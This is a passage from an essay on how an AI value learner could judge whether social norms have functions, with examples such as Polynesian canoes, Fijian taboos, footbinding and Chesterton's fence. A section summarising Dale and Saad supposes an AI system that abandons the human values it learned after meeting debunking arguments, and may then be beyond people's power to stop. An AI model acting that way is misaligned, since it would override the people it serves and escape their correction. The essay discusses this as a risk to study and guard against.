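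Among the 90 participants in Gothenburg, the quality of written theories improved over the first four people in each chain, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. The team also reused the pairs of wheels from the Lille test, without the "no difference" option, and found that scores were associated with neither theory quality nor wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues argue that the test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels, not comparing them. They also doubt that students who adjust a wheel through a computer can reveal much about how people without writing learned to make bows.

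The criticism undermines the claim that understanding stays the same while technology improves. It does not show that better understanding caused the improvement, since a person who inherits a fast wheel can work out a better theory by looking at it. The effect of the inherited theories may be the more useful result for a learner, because one that accepts the first explanation practitioners give may stop looking at other features that matter just as much.

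Evidence of understanding can also come from what people do when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that someone who copies a technique without knowing why it works can succeed while conditions stay the same, but may be unable to adapt it. A cook who runs out of ash might replace it with lime, which is also alkaline, or with sand, which only looks similar. Choosing lime suggests that the cook knows the alkali matters, but the cook might simply have learned both recipes, so a learner would want to see what the cook does with an unfamiliar substitute.

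People may also understand more than they can put into words. The usual example of blind copying is the processing of cassava, a root that can contain dangerous toxins. Cognition and Culture's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* questions this example, and its title suggests that taste may play a part. Toxic cassava is bitter, so cooks who process it until the bitterness is gone may be relying on their senses as well as on tradition.

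### Do useful features change more slowly?

If a feature matters to survival, most changes to it should be harmful and so disappear, while a decorative feature can change freely. Rates of change might therefore distinguish functional features from decorative ones, even when nobody can measure their effects any longer.

*Natural selection and cultural rates of change* (Rogers and Ehrlich, 2008) tests this idea on the traditional canoes of Fiji and ten Polynesian island groups. Rogers and Ehrlich used descriptions published in the 1930s to list 134 features and record which island groups had them. They classed 96 features as functional, such as how builders attached an outrigger, the float that steadies a canoe. They classed the other 38 as symbolic, such as carved figureheads and inlaid shell.

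The distance between two island groups is the number of features found in only one of them divided by the number found in either. If two groups had 40 functional features between them and shared 30, the distance would be 10/40, or 0.25. Since all the groups descend from the same early settlers, a greater distance suggests faster change.

The functional features had changed more slowly. In an ordinary statistical test, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was about 1 in 76 million. But the 55 pairs come from only eleven island groups, each appearing in ten pairs, so they are not 55 separate pieces of evidence. Rogers and Ehrlich therefore shuffled the labels "functional" and "symbolic" among the features 10,000 times. A difference as large as the real one appeared 56 times, which is still fairly strong evidence but much weaker than the first test suggested.

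The result is harder to interpret than it looks, because selection slows change when existing designs are good but speeds it up when better designs are spreading or islands need different canoes. Rogers and Ehrlich said in advance that functional features might change either faster or slower, so only equal rates would have counted against their hypothesis. Fast change also doesn't show that a feature is useless. They suggest that islanders may have deliberately made their decorations different from their neighbours', and that distinctive canoe profiles may have helped crews recognise one another at a distance in war. If so, some of the "symbolic" features had a function that favoured rapid change.

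Beheim and Bell (2011), in *Inheritance, ecology and the evolution of the canoes of east Oceania*, address the objection that many processes could produce such a difference in rates. They reduced the list to 65 features by merging or dropping some, then compared 27 statistical models. Some models predicted an island group's canoes from those of the people who had settled it or traded with it, some from its geography, and some from both. For the features as a whole, models that used both kinds of information did far better than the rest, but no model explained the decorations well.

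Fit with local conditions is a separate clue to function. People on low coral islands, where large trees are scarce, built hulls from planks lashed together, while people with larger trees could hollow out a trunk. If a norm varies from place to place as its supposed function predicts, chance becomes a less convincing explanation. But Beheim and Bell warn that the choice of features matters. Hawaii and New Zealand had the fewest of the 65 features, perhaps because the list left out designs found only there.

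### Comparing a practice with chance

Another test starts from what pure copying would produce. In a neutral model, no variant has any advantage. Each newcomer copies someone at random, except for a small share μ who invent something new. If *N* people copy from one another in this way, the chance that two people picked at random have the same variant settles at about

1 / (1 + 2*N*μ).

In the neutral model, people copy variants of a practice from one another at random and occasionally invent new ones. With 500 people and an innovation rate of 1%, the long-run chance that two randomly chosen people share a variant is 1/11, or about 9%. If the real figure were 40%, the neutral model would seem to be wrong. People might be copying whatever is already popular, or one variant might be better than the others.

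But the model also gives 40% for a group of 75 people with the same innovation rate. Someone who counted 500 villagers, without realising that only 75 of them influence what the rest do, would see evidence of selection where there was only chance. The opposite mistake is also possible. If half of all parents want a popular name for their baby and half want an unusual one, the two preferences can largely cancel out, and the overall pattern may look like random copying even though no parent chose at random.

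Researchers have applied neutral models to first names, dog breeds and ancient pottery. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* (Billiard and Alvergne, 2017) describes how two teams drew different conclusions from the same pots, made in western Germany about 7,000 years ago. One team found that the decorations fitted a neutral model. The other used different statistics and concluded that potters had favoured rare designs in the later part of the period. Neither team tested whether the difference between the model and the pots was statistically significant. A later study with a better method rejected the neutral model.

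A good fit would not have shown that the pots were useless, because neutral models compare variants with one another. First names, for example, may drift in popularity while naming people remains indispensable.

A practice can also owe its spread partly to chance and partly to its usefulness. *The fundamentals of cultural adaptation* (Fogarty and Kandler, 2020) models a custom that makes no difference until the environment changes and then becomes useful. Suppose a group has 100 members and, after the change, people who follow the custom are 10% more likely to be copied. By the paper's formulas, a custom that one person invents after the change has about a 9% chance of spreading to the whole group. A custom that already existed but had not yet spread to everyone has about a 54% chance, because on average 19 people had picked it up by chance.

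An observer who arrived later would find everyone following a useful custom. Its usefulness would partly explain its spread, but the custom might well have vanished without its lucky start.

### The same custom in different places

When unconnected groups arrive at the same practice, coincidence is a poor explanation. Henrich and Henrich mention that foragers and farmers in several parts of the world have elaborate ways of removing toxins from acorns, cycads and cassava. They also cite research finding that people in warmer climates, where meat spoils faster, cook meat with more of the spices that kill germs.

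A norm may recur across cultures for reasons other than its usefulness. People everywhere seem to form taboos about meat more readily than about plants. Henrich and Henrich suggest that this readiness evolved because meat often carries parasites, and that avoidance of safe meat is a by-product. Taboos on pork appear in many cultures, but a learner that took this as proof of a benefit would overlook the people who eat pork without harm.

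The more common problem is shared ancestry. In the early 1930s, an anthropologist recorded pregnancy taboos at the opposite end of Fiji from Yasawa, with the same Fijian phrase for the forbidden fish. *Adaptive Taboos*, the supplement to Henrich and Henrich's study, reports similar taboos elsewhere in Oceania. These reports suggest that the taboos are old and stable. But the shared phrase suggests that people at the two ends of Fiji inherited the taboo from a common source, or that one group learned it from the other, rather than each discovering it separately.

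Useful practices carry traces of ancestry just as useless ones do. In 2009, Rogers, Feldman and Ehrlich used canoe features to work out where Polynesian societies came from and in what order they arose. According to the abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, the results were stronger with functional features than with symbolic ones. A learner therefore can't avoid the problem of shared ancestry by looking only at practices that seem practical.

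### When a custom stops

If a norm serves a purpose, stopping it should have an effect. The Fijian study partly tests this, because the taboos lapse for each woman when she is no longer pregnant or breastfeeding. Her yearly risk of poisoning is then 7%, compared with 2.7% during breastfeeding. Since the same women are compared with themselves, lasting differences between careful and careless women can't explain the result. But other things also change when a woman stops breastfeeding, and they could affect her risk too.

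Farmers in southern Europe, and later in the southern United States, took up maize but mostly didn't cook it with an alkali such as ash. Pellagra became common among poor people who ate little else. People who ate the same maize with plenty of meat and milk generally escaped the disease, because those foods supplied the missing nutrients. Someone who studied only wealthy households would have concluded that cooking maize with ash achieved nothing.

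A harmless lapse can also mislead because people often drop a practice when they no longer need it. Outriggers steadied the narrow canoes that Polynesians could make from most island trees. Beheim and Bell explain that settlers in New Zealand found trees so large that a single hull was stable enough, and outriggers and double hulls eventually disappeared there. Even if nobody drowned as a result, this would not show that outriggers had been useless on other islands.

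A useful rule can lapse without visible harm. The effects may take too long to appear, as with the delayed poison in Köster and colleagues' simulation, or similar rules may still prevent the damage. A learner that observes a lapse therefore needs to know what else changed, what took the rule's place and how soon any damage should have appeared.

### Adding the findings together

Since each kind of evidence can mislead, a learner has to combine several. Suppose a village forbids people to eat a certain river fish in summer, and the learner wants to know whether the ban prevents illness. From experience with similar rules, it thinks that one in five works, so the odds that this one does are 1 to 4. It then learns three things:

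- Families that keep the ban have fewer stomach illnesses, which is 3 times as likely if the ban works.
- An unrelated people on another continent has the same ban on the same kind of fish, which is 2 times as likely if the ban works.
- In one summer when hardly anyone kept the ban, illness did not rise, which is only 0.5 times as likely if the ban works.

If the findings are independent, the learner can multiply:

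1/4 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3/4.

The odds that the ban serves a purpose, which were low before, are now 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 0.43.

"Independent" here means that, once the learner knows whether the ban works, one finding doesn't help predict another. Suppose the people on the other continent later split into three societies that all keep the ban. A learner that counted each society as a separate finding would multiply the odds by 2 three times instead of once, giving 1/4 × 3 × 8 × 0.5 = 3, a probability of 75%. With ten such societies, the probability would be 99.7%, even though people might have come up with the ban only once.

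The two extra societies provide some evidence, because each could have dropped the ban after the split. If a society keeps a useful ban 95% of the time and a useless one 90% of the time, each extra society multiplies the odds that the ban is useful by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. This brings the final probability to 46%, hardly more than with one society.

The ratios are estimates, and the final probability is sensitive to them. If the families that keep the ban are also richer and have cleaner water, the first ratio might be 1.5 instead of 3, which would lower the probability from 43% to 27%. A learner should therefore report a range and look first for the evidence that would narrow it most.

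### What an AI could learn from text and records

The calculation above concerns what the ban does now. The hypothesis that the village has the ban because it prevents illness is a separate one, and the same findings may have quite different likelihood ratios for it.

| Evidence | Bearing on selected effect | Bearing on causal role | Availability in text and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | Limited, though finding no effect under the original conditions counts heavily against it | Direct | Sometimes, if records show both who followed the norm and what happened to them |
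| People's own reasons | Can reveal why people keep or enforce the norm | Weak, except for effects that people can easily see | Plentiful in interviews, letters and debates |
| Rate of change | Some, if the comparison is between features with the same history | Little | Good for objects in museums and for dated laws |
| Comparison with a neutral model | Some, but only about why one variant beat another | Almost none | Good for names, products and other things that people count |
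| Recurrence in unrelated groups | Some | Some, if conditions are similar | Good, but the learner also needs to know how the groups are related |
| Removal | Strong if people restore the norm because of what went wrong | Strong if little else changed | Good for repealed laws, poor for customs that fade |

An AI system that can read millions of documents has an advantage with several of these. It could search old council minutes for the reasons people gave for keeping a rule, which might reveal the feedback loop that a selected effect requires. Rogers and Ehrlich used 134 canoe features, and Beheim and Bell used 65. A system that read the same descriptions could also repeat the analysis with hundreds of reasonable feature lists and see how often the result held up.

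An AI that reads so much can also easily count the same evidence twice. Henrich and Henrich write that their poisoning rates "do not decisively show" that the taboos themselves are responsible, but papers that cite them tend to drop this caution. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* states that research in Fiji showed the taboos reduced the chance of fish poisoning during pregnancy by 30%, and the South African study likewise describes the Fijian taboos as effectively protecting mother and child. Treating these as three findings would be the same mistake as treating three related societies as independent cases. The system needs to trace each claim back to the original measurements.

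Written records are also uneven, because people write more about rules they dispute than about rules everyone follows. A norm that works well may therefore leave fewer traces than one that causes trouble. Some of the most useful evidence may not exist until someone runs a test. For example, an AI can't learn from reading whether smoking the feathers helps an Awá arrow fly if nobody has ever shot arrows with smoked and unsmoked feathers side by side.

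## Whether having a function is a reason to keep a norm

A learner that is nearly certain a norm has a function can't conclude from that alone that people should keep it. It also needs to know that what the norm does is good, and good for the people it burdens. The wage ban at the firm that underpays women has a function, but the women would be glad to see it go.

Taken strictly, the last part would rule out too much, including quarantine, which confines an infected traveller for the benefit of everyone else and which most people think is fair. A burden can be justified without benefiting the person who carries it, if that person could accept the reasons for it. A learner therefore has to identify who carries the burden before it can assess whether they could accept those reasons.

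### Footbinding

Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years. When a girl was between six and eight, her family bent her four smaller toes under the foot and forced the sole towards the heel. They kept the foot tightly bandaged day and night to make it about four inches long. The pain was extreme for the first six to ten years. Binding could cause ulcers, gangrene and paralysis, and perhaps one girl in ten died of it. In 1835 between 50% and 80% of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the place.

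Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argues that footbinding was a convention that persisted because of marriage. Families believed that men would not marry a woman with natural feet, and men believed that such a woman would be unfaithful. While everyone believed this, a family that stopped on its own would damage its daughter's prospects, so some people followed the custom even though they thought it useless.

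The figures below are invented, but they follow Mackie's reasoning. The points measure how well off a typical family is, counting both the daughter's marriage and her suffering.

| Share of other families that don't bind | Points for binding | Points for not binding |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 4.8 | 4 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 100% | 6 | 10 |

When everyone else binds, a family does better by binding too. But if all the families stopped, each would have 10 points instead of 4.

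Footbinding has a function on both of the main accounts. It made daughters marriageable, which helps explain why families kept it up, and it played a part in how they arranged marriages. Whether it was good for the girls depends on the comparison the learner chooses. A bound girl was arguably better off than if she had been the only unbound girl in town, and much worse off than if nobody in town had bound. A learner that imagined changing one family at a time would conclude that the practice was good for the girls.

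Imperial bans on footbinding in 1665 and 1847 failed. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The table suggests why a promise could help. If 40% of families stop together, they are no worse off than before, but each could still gain 0.8 points by going back to binding. Once more than 50% have stopped, families no longer gain by going back, so they don't need a promise. The reformers also taught people about the harm. If that lowered the value of binding by 2 points, whatever share of families had stopped, the tipping point would fall to 25%, and the 40% who had promised would be more than enough to pass it.

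In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area, the share with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures presumably describe girls of binding age, since many older women with bound feet were still alive.

The anthropologist Hill Gates doubts that the societies did much to end footbinding outside the cities and the elite. The people Gates surveyed almost never remembered hearing any campaigning against it. Gates found footbinding more common where women with bound feet could do the available work, such as making textiles at home, and argues that it declined as factory goods replaced that work. Mackie thinks the explanations are compatible. Under either explanation, families had a reason to bind their daughters' feet, even though it harmed the girls.

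### Who gains

Mackie suspects that footbinding began as a benefit to one man, the emperor. He kept thousands of women and wanted to be sure that their children were his, and women who could barely walk were easier to guard. Families who hoped to place a daughter at court copied the practice, and each social rank then copied the one above. Mackie compares this to a theatre where the tallest people take the front row and stand up. Everyone behind has to stand as well, and they see no better than when they were all sitting.

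There is little evidence for this origin. The earliest clear record of footbinding is an eleventh-century poem praising a dancer, and other scholars have proposed that it began as a fashion or as a way for the Chinese to distinguish themselves from invaders. But the theatre example shows how a practice can spread through competition and leave nearly everyone worse off.

Barrett and Armstrong (2023), in *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand*, give other examples. Believers may compete to prove their devotion with ever more demanding displays, and families caught in a cycle of revenge may suffer even more if they leave it. Evolutionary theorists can call such behaviour adaptive because a person who dropped it would do worse in current circumstances, even if the whole community would like to escape it.

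Some norms mainly serve the people who promote them. André, Baumard and Boyer (2023), in *Cultural evolution from the producers' standpoint*, argue that researchers have paid too much attention to the people who adopt a piece of culture and too little to those who create it. A lullaby helps both the parent and the baby. A cult leader gains money and labour at the followers' expense. Diviners and shamans often gain status from rituals that may do little for their clients, although André and colleagues accept that this needs checking case by case.

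A learner could usefully ask who produces a norm and what they get from it. It should be more wary of assuming that somebody must gain, as André and colleagues do on the grounds that "there is no such thing as free cheesecake". That assumption is close to the adaptationist presumption, and it would lead a learner to look for a beneficiary behind every norm, including those that spread by chance. They also measure gains by reproductive success, which may differ from what people want.

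### Accidents worth keeping

The converse argument is that people can drop a norm because it is an accident. It is also missing a premise, that only a function could give people a reason to keep something.

Suppose people in one valley pronounce a vowel unusually, only because of chance differences in how children copied their parents. Children pick it up without trying, and nobody keeps it for any effect it has. But someone who left the valley years ago may love to hear it, and would be sorry if an AI tutor trained the local children out of it.

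A learner that looks only for effects will also misread some norms. Hindriks and Guala point out that certain norms, such as established ways of greeting people, are part of a valuable result rather than a cause of it. A polite greeting may have no useful consequence later, but exchanging it is a way of treating each other with respect. A different greeting would do equally well in principle, though people who grew up with this one might feel slighted without it.

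If the valley's schools began teaching the vowel because people loved it, pleasing people would become a selected effect of the vowel, but their reason for wanting it would not change.

Attachment can also be outweighed. Many people thought bound feet beautiful, and that was a poor reason to break a child's foot.

A value's origin is therefore separate from its standing, meaning whether people have good reason to hold it now. Racial concepts illustrate the difference. *Purity and Practical Reason* (Smyth, 2023) recounts the philosopher Charles Mills's argument that these concepts became prominent because they made European conquest and slavery seem acceptable. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah has described how many people have since built their identities and values around them. The history is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't settle what those people should now do with an identity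 that matters to them.

### Judging an institution separately from explaining it

Hindriks and Guala address the gap between function and value by adding a second notion of function. Besides its selected effect, an institution can have a teleological function, which is the value it secures or the value people think it should secure. For example, a university may officially aim to spread knowledge but last because it helps well-connected families keep their connections.

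Someone who wants to reform the university can assign it a purpose, see how far it falls short and rearrange its parts. Knowing why the university persists helps, because a reformer who removed the connections might lose the money too.

Hindriks and Guala deliberately leave open which values to use. They write that supporters of anarchism and of totalitarianism could both apply their framework, and they count this as an advantage over theories that build one moral code into the definition of an institution. The strongest objection is that a value learner needs the values they leave out. Their distinction would stop it from treating survival as merit, but it would still have to find out which purposes people want the university to serve.

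### Ethics as a technology

Kitcher (2012), in *Précis of The Ethical Project*, tries to derive value from function by treating ethics as a technology. Our ancestors lived in small groups, much as chimpanzees do. They could respond unselfishly to one another's wishes, which Kitcher calls psychological altruism, but they often failed to, and the resulting quarrels took a long time to settle. The first rules probably required people to share and forbade them to start fights. On this account, the original function of ethics was to remedy failures of altruism.

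Ethical progress then resembles progress in transport. People build better vehicles without having an ideal vehicle in mind, and each solution creates new problems, such as the need for traffic rules. Ethics likewise progresses when it serves its functions better.

Kitcher's main example is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker who drew up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman at an employer's request and felt uneasy about it. Woolman spent years discussing slavery with other Christians and became a tireless opponent of it. Kitcher attributes the progress to a long and badly flawed conversation, in which people gradually recognised that ignoring the wishes of enslaved people was a failure of altruism. He finds no moment at which Woolman discovered a moral fact. Footbinding would also be a failure of altruism, because it ignores the girls' wishes.

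This account is attractive for a value learner because it explains how one function could be a standard for judging others. But it is hard to say what the original function was. If it was to reduce conflict, a group could fulfil it by frightening its weaker members into silence. The function may instead have been to respond to everyone's wishes, even when ignoring them caused no trouble. The early history doesn't establish this, since small groups may have responded to ignored wishes only when ignoring them led to quarrels.

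In *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, Braddock and Rosenberg (2012) doubt that history contains the long-term moral progress that Kitcher needs. They also raise David Hume's challenge to anyone who derives what people ought to do from facts about what they do. Kitcher replies that facts can show how to perform the functions of ethics better, at least when those functions don't conflict. He asks anyone who rejects ethics altogether what the alternative would be, other than a return to the tense life of our ancestors.

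But a slave owner need not reject ethics altogether. The owner may want rules that protect other owners, and societies with such rules have lasted for centuries. Kitcher also accepts that functions can conflict, as when a society develops the talents of a few at the expense of equality. He proposes resolving such conflicts through an ideal conversation among all human beings, including future ones, in which people have their facts right and take one another's wishes seriously. The resolution then depends largely on agreement, and the original function is one consideration that people bring to the conversation.

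### Ideas with a practical point

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz thinks a story about an idea's practical point can give people a reason to keep it. In *Précis*, Queloz (2024) calls this method pragmatic genealogy. The genealogist imagines a community with a few basic needs and asks why its members would adopt the idea, then adds real history to explain the form the idea takes today. David Hume's account of property is an early example. People who can't rely on keeping what they have will quarrel over it, so they have reason to respect one another's possessions. If we share their need for secure possessions, we have the same reason.

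Queloz uses the method to explain practices that work only because people follow them for reasons other than their usefulness. Truthfulness seems to be one. A group benefits when its members can rely on what they hear, but someone who told the truth only when it was useful would be hard to rely on. So truthfulness is useful only if people value it for its own sake. If a learner found this function and advised people to tell the truth only when doing so served it, the learner would destroy what it was trying to preserve. Queloz thinks people can learn what such a practice does without losing their commitment to it, and may even become more committed.

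Smyth objects that it is too easy to find reasons for a practice by imagining a community that benefits from it. Suppose 200 elves with five skin colours keep going hungry because nobody specialises in any job. They decide to assign jobs by colour, and they prosper. Human beings also have different skin colours and need a division of labour, so the story appears to show that racial concepts are useful to us, a conclusion nobody should accept. A defender could point out that people can divide work without sorting by colour, but many useful practices have alternatives, so this reply would weaken some of the genealogies Queloz wants to keep.

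Smyth also argues that if we need real history to correct the story, it would be simpler to start with the history. This is a good rule when records exist. Queloz would reply that some practices are so basic that every society on record already had them, and for those an imagined starting point may be the only one available.

The most important objection here is that a norm's function may give only some people a reason to keep it. Property rights may meet a general need for security, but in a society that treats some people as property, they keep those people from meeting their own needs. Smyth argues that an enslaved person would have no reason to support the institution, or at most a very weak one. A genealogy can show that a practice is useful to a group without showing what it does to some of the group's members.

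### If evolution explains our values

Kitcher and Queloz hope that learning where an idea came from will support it. Evolutionary debunking arguments instead use an idea's origin to cast doubt on it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate them with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill that causes this belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

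In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street argued that natural selection has influenced our values in a similar way, favouring those that helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not they were true. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, selection would have led us to them only by a remarkable coincidence. Street didn't conclude that our values are worthless, because on Street's view moral truths depend on our own attitudes, so there are no independent truths that evolution could have led us away from.

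An AI system might accept the argument without accepting Street's way out. Dale and Saad describe an ambitious version of the argument on which human values are deeply mistaken and nobody can correct them. A system that believed this would have no reason to keep serving the values it had learned. Narrower versions are also risky. A system might reasonably learn to distrust people's indifference to animals because it stems from a tendency to favour one's own group. It might then apply the same reasoning to people's special concern for friends and family.

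A learner that investigates where norms come from is especially at risk of debunking too much. Some debunking is sound. The belief that bound feet were good for a girl's health probably persisted because of the marriage market, and medical evidence shows it was false. The learner can reject that belief because it still has other values to rely on, such as concern for the girl's pain. But that concern has an evolutionary origin too, so a learner that debunked everything would lose its grounds for objecting to footbinding.

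Dale and Saad doubt that inverse reinforcement learning would prevent this. A system could infer people's values correctly and then abandon them when it met a debunking argument. Training it on good responses would be hard, because experts disagree about which responses are good. Hiding the arguments from it would probably fail too, since a capable system could find them online or work them out.

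They conclude that an AI system should lean towards changing its values too little. People can later correct a system that keeps a mistaken value, but they may not be able to stop a powerful one that has discarded a sound value. They suggest giving power to a group of AI systems with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. In one proposed test, the systems would receive made-up evidence that the belief that early death is bad comes from evolution and tracks no moral truth. The systems would then vote on whether to kill an imaginary person in return for a slightly larger budget.

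The preference for changing too little seems right for values as basic as this one, but less so for particular norms. A cautious system in nineteenth-century China would have left footbinding alone, and a later correction would have come too late for girls whose families had already bound their feet.

### Asking what people would accept

A learner could instead ask whether people would accept a norm, whatever its function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AI systems serving many people should follow standards those people agree on despite their different values. The proposal draws on contractualism, the view that a rule is justified if the people it affects could agree to it on fair terms. In one version, the standards must be justified to each person on grounds that nobody can reasonably reject. This version directly addresses the premise about who bears the costs,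 because someone speaking for a six-year-old girl could reasonably reject footbinding.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests that, because people often can't meet to agree on norms, an AI system could follow the norms they would hypothetically have agreed on. Working these out in full is rarely feasible, so the paper proposes that AI systems use less demanding approximations suited to the situation. For instance, an assistant in a clinic might follow the queue and consider what patients would agree to only when an unusual case came up. Contractualism is attractive partly because it is meant to stop any one party from imposing its views on the rest.

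Agreement and function often give the same verdict, but not always:

| Norm | If functions decide | If informed agreement decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cooks call "behind" | Keep | Keep |
| Staff print three copies for departments that have merged | Drop | Drop |
| A firm forbids staff to discuss wages | Keep | Drop, because underpaid staff could reasonably object |
| Families bind their daughters' feet | Keep | Drop, if families can stop together |
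| A valley has its own way of saying a vowel | No reason to keep | Keep, if people are fond of it |
| Cooks prepare maize with ash without knowing that it prevents pellagra | Keep | Keep, if people learn what the ash does |

The maize example shows why a norm's function still matters when people can agree to keep or drop it. People who thought the ash only softened the husks might agree to give it up. Their agreement doesn't mean much unless they know what the norm does, and a learner could find that out for them.

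Functions can also help people see why they should accept a change. *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem* (Queloz 2022) asks why anyone should adopt a new concept that an expert recommends. A more precise or consistent concept is not necessarily better for people who weren't looking for precision, so the expert has to consider what concepts do for their users. An AI system that proposed a new norm would face much the same question about why people should adopt it.

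The main weakness of agreement as a test is that a norm can shape what people are willing to accept. Mackie cites interviews with Sudanese women who had undergone a severe form of genital cutting as girls. They said they urinated normally, but when the interviewer asked how long it took, they answered about 15 minutes. They had never experienced anything else. Mackie says some of the beliefs that support such customs are traps, because testing them would be too risky for any one person.

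People's answers can also depend on whether they are asked what everyone should do or what they plan to do themselves. In a survey of 110 Somali university students in 1980, 60% of the women and 58% of the men favored abolishing genital cutting, but 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned to have it done to their own daughters. A learner that inferred values from conduct would conclude that most of the women supported the practice. It would find out that most of them opposed it only if it asked what they wanted everyone to do. The students were a small and educated group, so the figures are weak evidence about Somalia as a whole.

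Hypothetical agreement brings a further risk, because the learner has to predict what people would think after reflection. It must decide which facts and arguments they would consider. If it included a sweeping debunking argument, it might predict an agreement that no living person would recognise. The learner could then impose its own views while believing it was following everyone else's.

Actual agreement is a useful check where people can reach it. In 1998 Mackie learned that villages in Senegal had begun making public pledges to end genital cutting, much like those of the Chinese societies. The reformers there had never heard of Mackie's theory. After the village of Malicounda succeeded with its pledge, nearby villages discussed the matter and wrote their own.

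## Keeping, changing or dropping a norm under uncertainty

A learner will often have to act before it knows whether a norm has a function. The best-known advice for this situation comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton, who imagined a fence across a road in *The Thing* (1929). One reformer sees no use for the fence and wants to clear it away. A wiser one refuses and tells him to "go away and think". If the first reformer comes back and can explain what the fence is for, the wiser one may let him destroy it.

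Chesterton argues that people build fences deliberately, presumably because they think the fences will do some good, so a person who finds a fence senseless has probably missed something. Someone who knows the fence's history can judge whether its purpose was bad from the start, became bad later or no longer applies. On this view, Joan of Arc's refusal to wear a skirt was especially justified because she knew why women wore skirts.

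As a rule for decisions, Chesterton's fence means keeping any norm you can't explain and judging the rest on their merits. Kevin Corcoran points out in Econlib's *Misusing Chesterton's Fence* (2022) that the rule doesn't protect a norm people do understand. He is replying to people who use the fence to defend economic regulation. Many critics of regulation already have an explanation for the rules, that industries lobbied for protection at the public's expense. That explanation may be wrong, but anyone who rejects it has to show why, and citing the fence doesn't do that. Similarly, a medieval tenant who knew that the ban on other mills existed to bring in the lord's fees could judge the ban on its merits.

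### Where the rule about fences goes wrong

Unlike a fence, a norm can arise without anyone designing it. If ten workshops all tie the same knot because of chance in copying, there is no purpose behind their shared choice. A learner that had to find one before allowing a change would wait forever or, more likely, make one up.

A forgotten purpose may be slight evidence against a norm. While a practice is needed, parents have a motive to teach their children what it is for, so a practice that people can no longer explain is somewhat more likely to have stopped mattering. But this doesn't apply to practices that nobody ever understood, such as cooking maize with ash.

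Finding the original reason for a norm may not help either. In *The problem with Chesterton's Fence*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant distinguishes why someone built a fence from why others have let it stand. A learner that found the religious reason for Sunday closing in the council minutes would have satisfied the rule but could still overlook the football league.

The rule can also justify keeping almost any practice. The LessWrong post even applies it to removing fences, arguing that this is a long-established practice in modern democracies, with a decent record, so nobody should interfere with it without fully understanding it. One example from the discussion is Britain's National Health Service. Many predictions about it were wrong, including the prediction that it would lower total medical spending, yet it has performed about as well as other rich countries' systems.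 Another participant replies that people thought about such reforms and debated them at length. Britain, for example, extended the vote in steps between 1832 and 1928. The decent record may also partly reflect selection, since the fences that are easiest to remove tend to have few defenders.

One argument for caution, from the same discussion, is that the better a safeguard works, the less useful it looks. Nobody sees the burglar who tried a locked door and left, or the collision that a cook's call prevented.

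People already tend to prefer whatever they have, so they don't need a rule to make them cautious about change. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60% chose what they had and 6% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58% chose what they had and 6% chose the reliable service. A value learner that surveyed one group would reach nearly the opposite conclusion from one that surveyed the other. Some customers may have adapted their homes to the service they had, but Bostrom and Ord cite many other studies with similar results.

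Their test for this bias applies when someone opposes a change to something that comes in degrees. Suppose the village's summer ban on a river fish lasts two months, and the elders say that a longer or shorter ban would be worse. Under the test, they must explain why two months would be the best length. They may have a good answer, such as that the village tried other lengths or that the fish are dangerous only in those months. Changing the dates might also cause confusion that outweighs the benefit, as many Americans think switching to the metric system would. If the elders have no answer, they may prefer two months simply because they are used to it.

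*Things have reasons* (Gaynor, 2025) gives Chesterton's fence a more modest role. It argues that a person deciding on a change should find and weigh the best arguments on each side, counting people's original reasons for building the fence among the arguments for keeping it. Used this way, the rule helps a learner decide where to look for reasons, but not what to do if it finds none. For that, the learner needs to estimate how much harm would come from keeping a useless norm and from changing or dropping a useful one.

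### One decision in numbers

The earlier calculation about the fish ban gave a probability of 3/7 that it prevents illness. Suppose that keeping the ban costs the village 2 points in lost meals, whether or not it works. Dropping it costs 20 points in illness if it works and nothing otherwise. The average cost of dropping it is therefore

3/7 × 20 = 8.6.

Keeping the ban is much better, even though it probably does nothing. Keeping it is better whenever the probability that it works is above 2/20, or 10%, so the learner doesn't need a precise estimate. Even the lower of the two earlier estimates, 27%, leads to the same decision.

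The learner could also suggest a trial in which some villagers eat the fish. If the trial costs 0.5 and always reveals the truth, the village can keep the ban if it works and drop it if it doesn't:

0.5 + 3/7 × 2 + 4/7 × 0 = 1.36.

This is the best option so far. Now suppose the trial misses a real effect half the time, though it never reports an effect that isn't there. If the village drops the ban whenever the trial finds nothing, the average cost is

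0.5 + 3/7 × (½ × 2 + ½ × 20) + 4/7 × 0 = 5.2.

| | Cost if the ban works | Cost if it does nothing | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ban | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Drop the ban | 20 | 0 | 8.6 |
| Run a perfect trial and follow the result | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.36 |
| Run a trial that misses half of real effects and follow the result | 11.5 | 0.5 | 5.2 |

With the weaker trial, the village does best to keep the ban and skip the trial. The trial is no use even to a careful learner who doesn't take its result at face value. If it finds nothing, the probability that the ban works falls only from 3/7 to 3/11, or 27%, and dropping the ban would still mean an average loss of 5.5. The village should keep the ban whatever the trial finds, so running the trial would lose 0.5 for no benefit.

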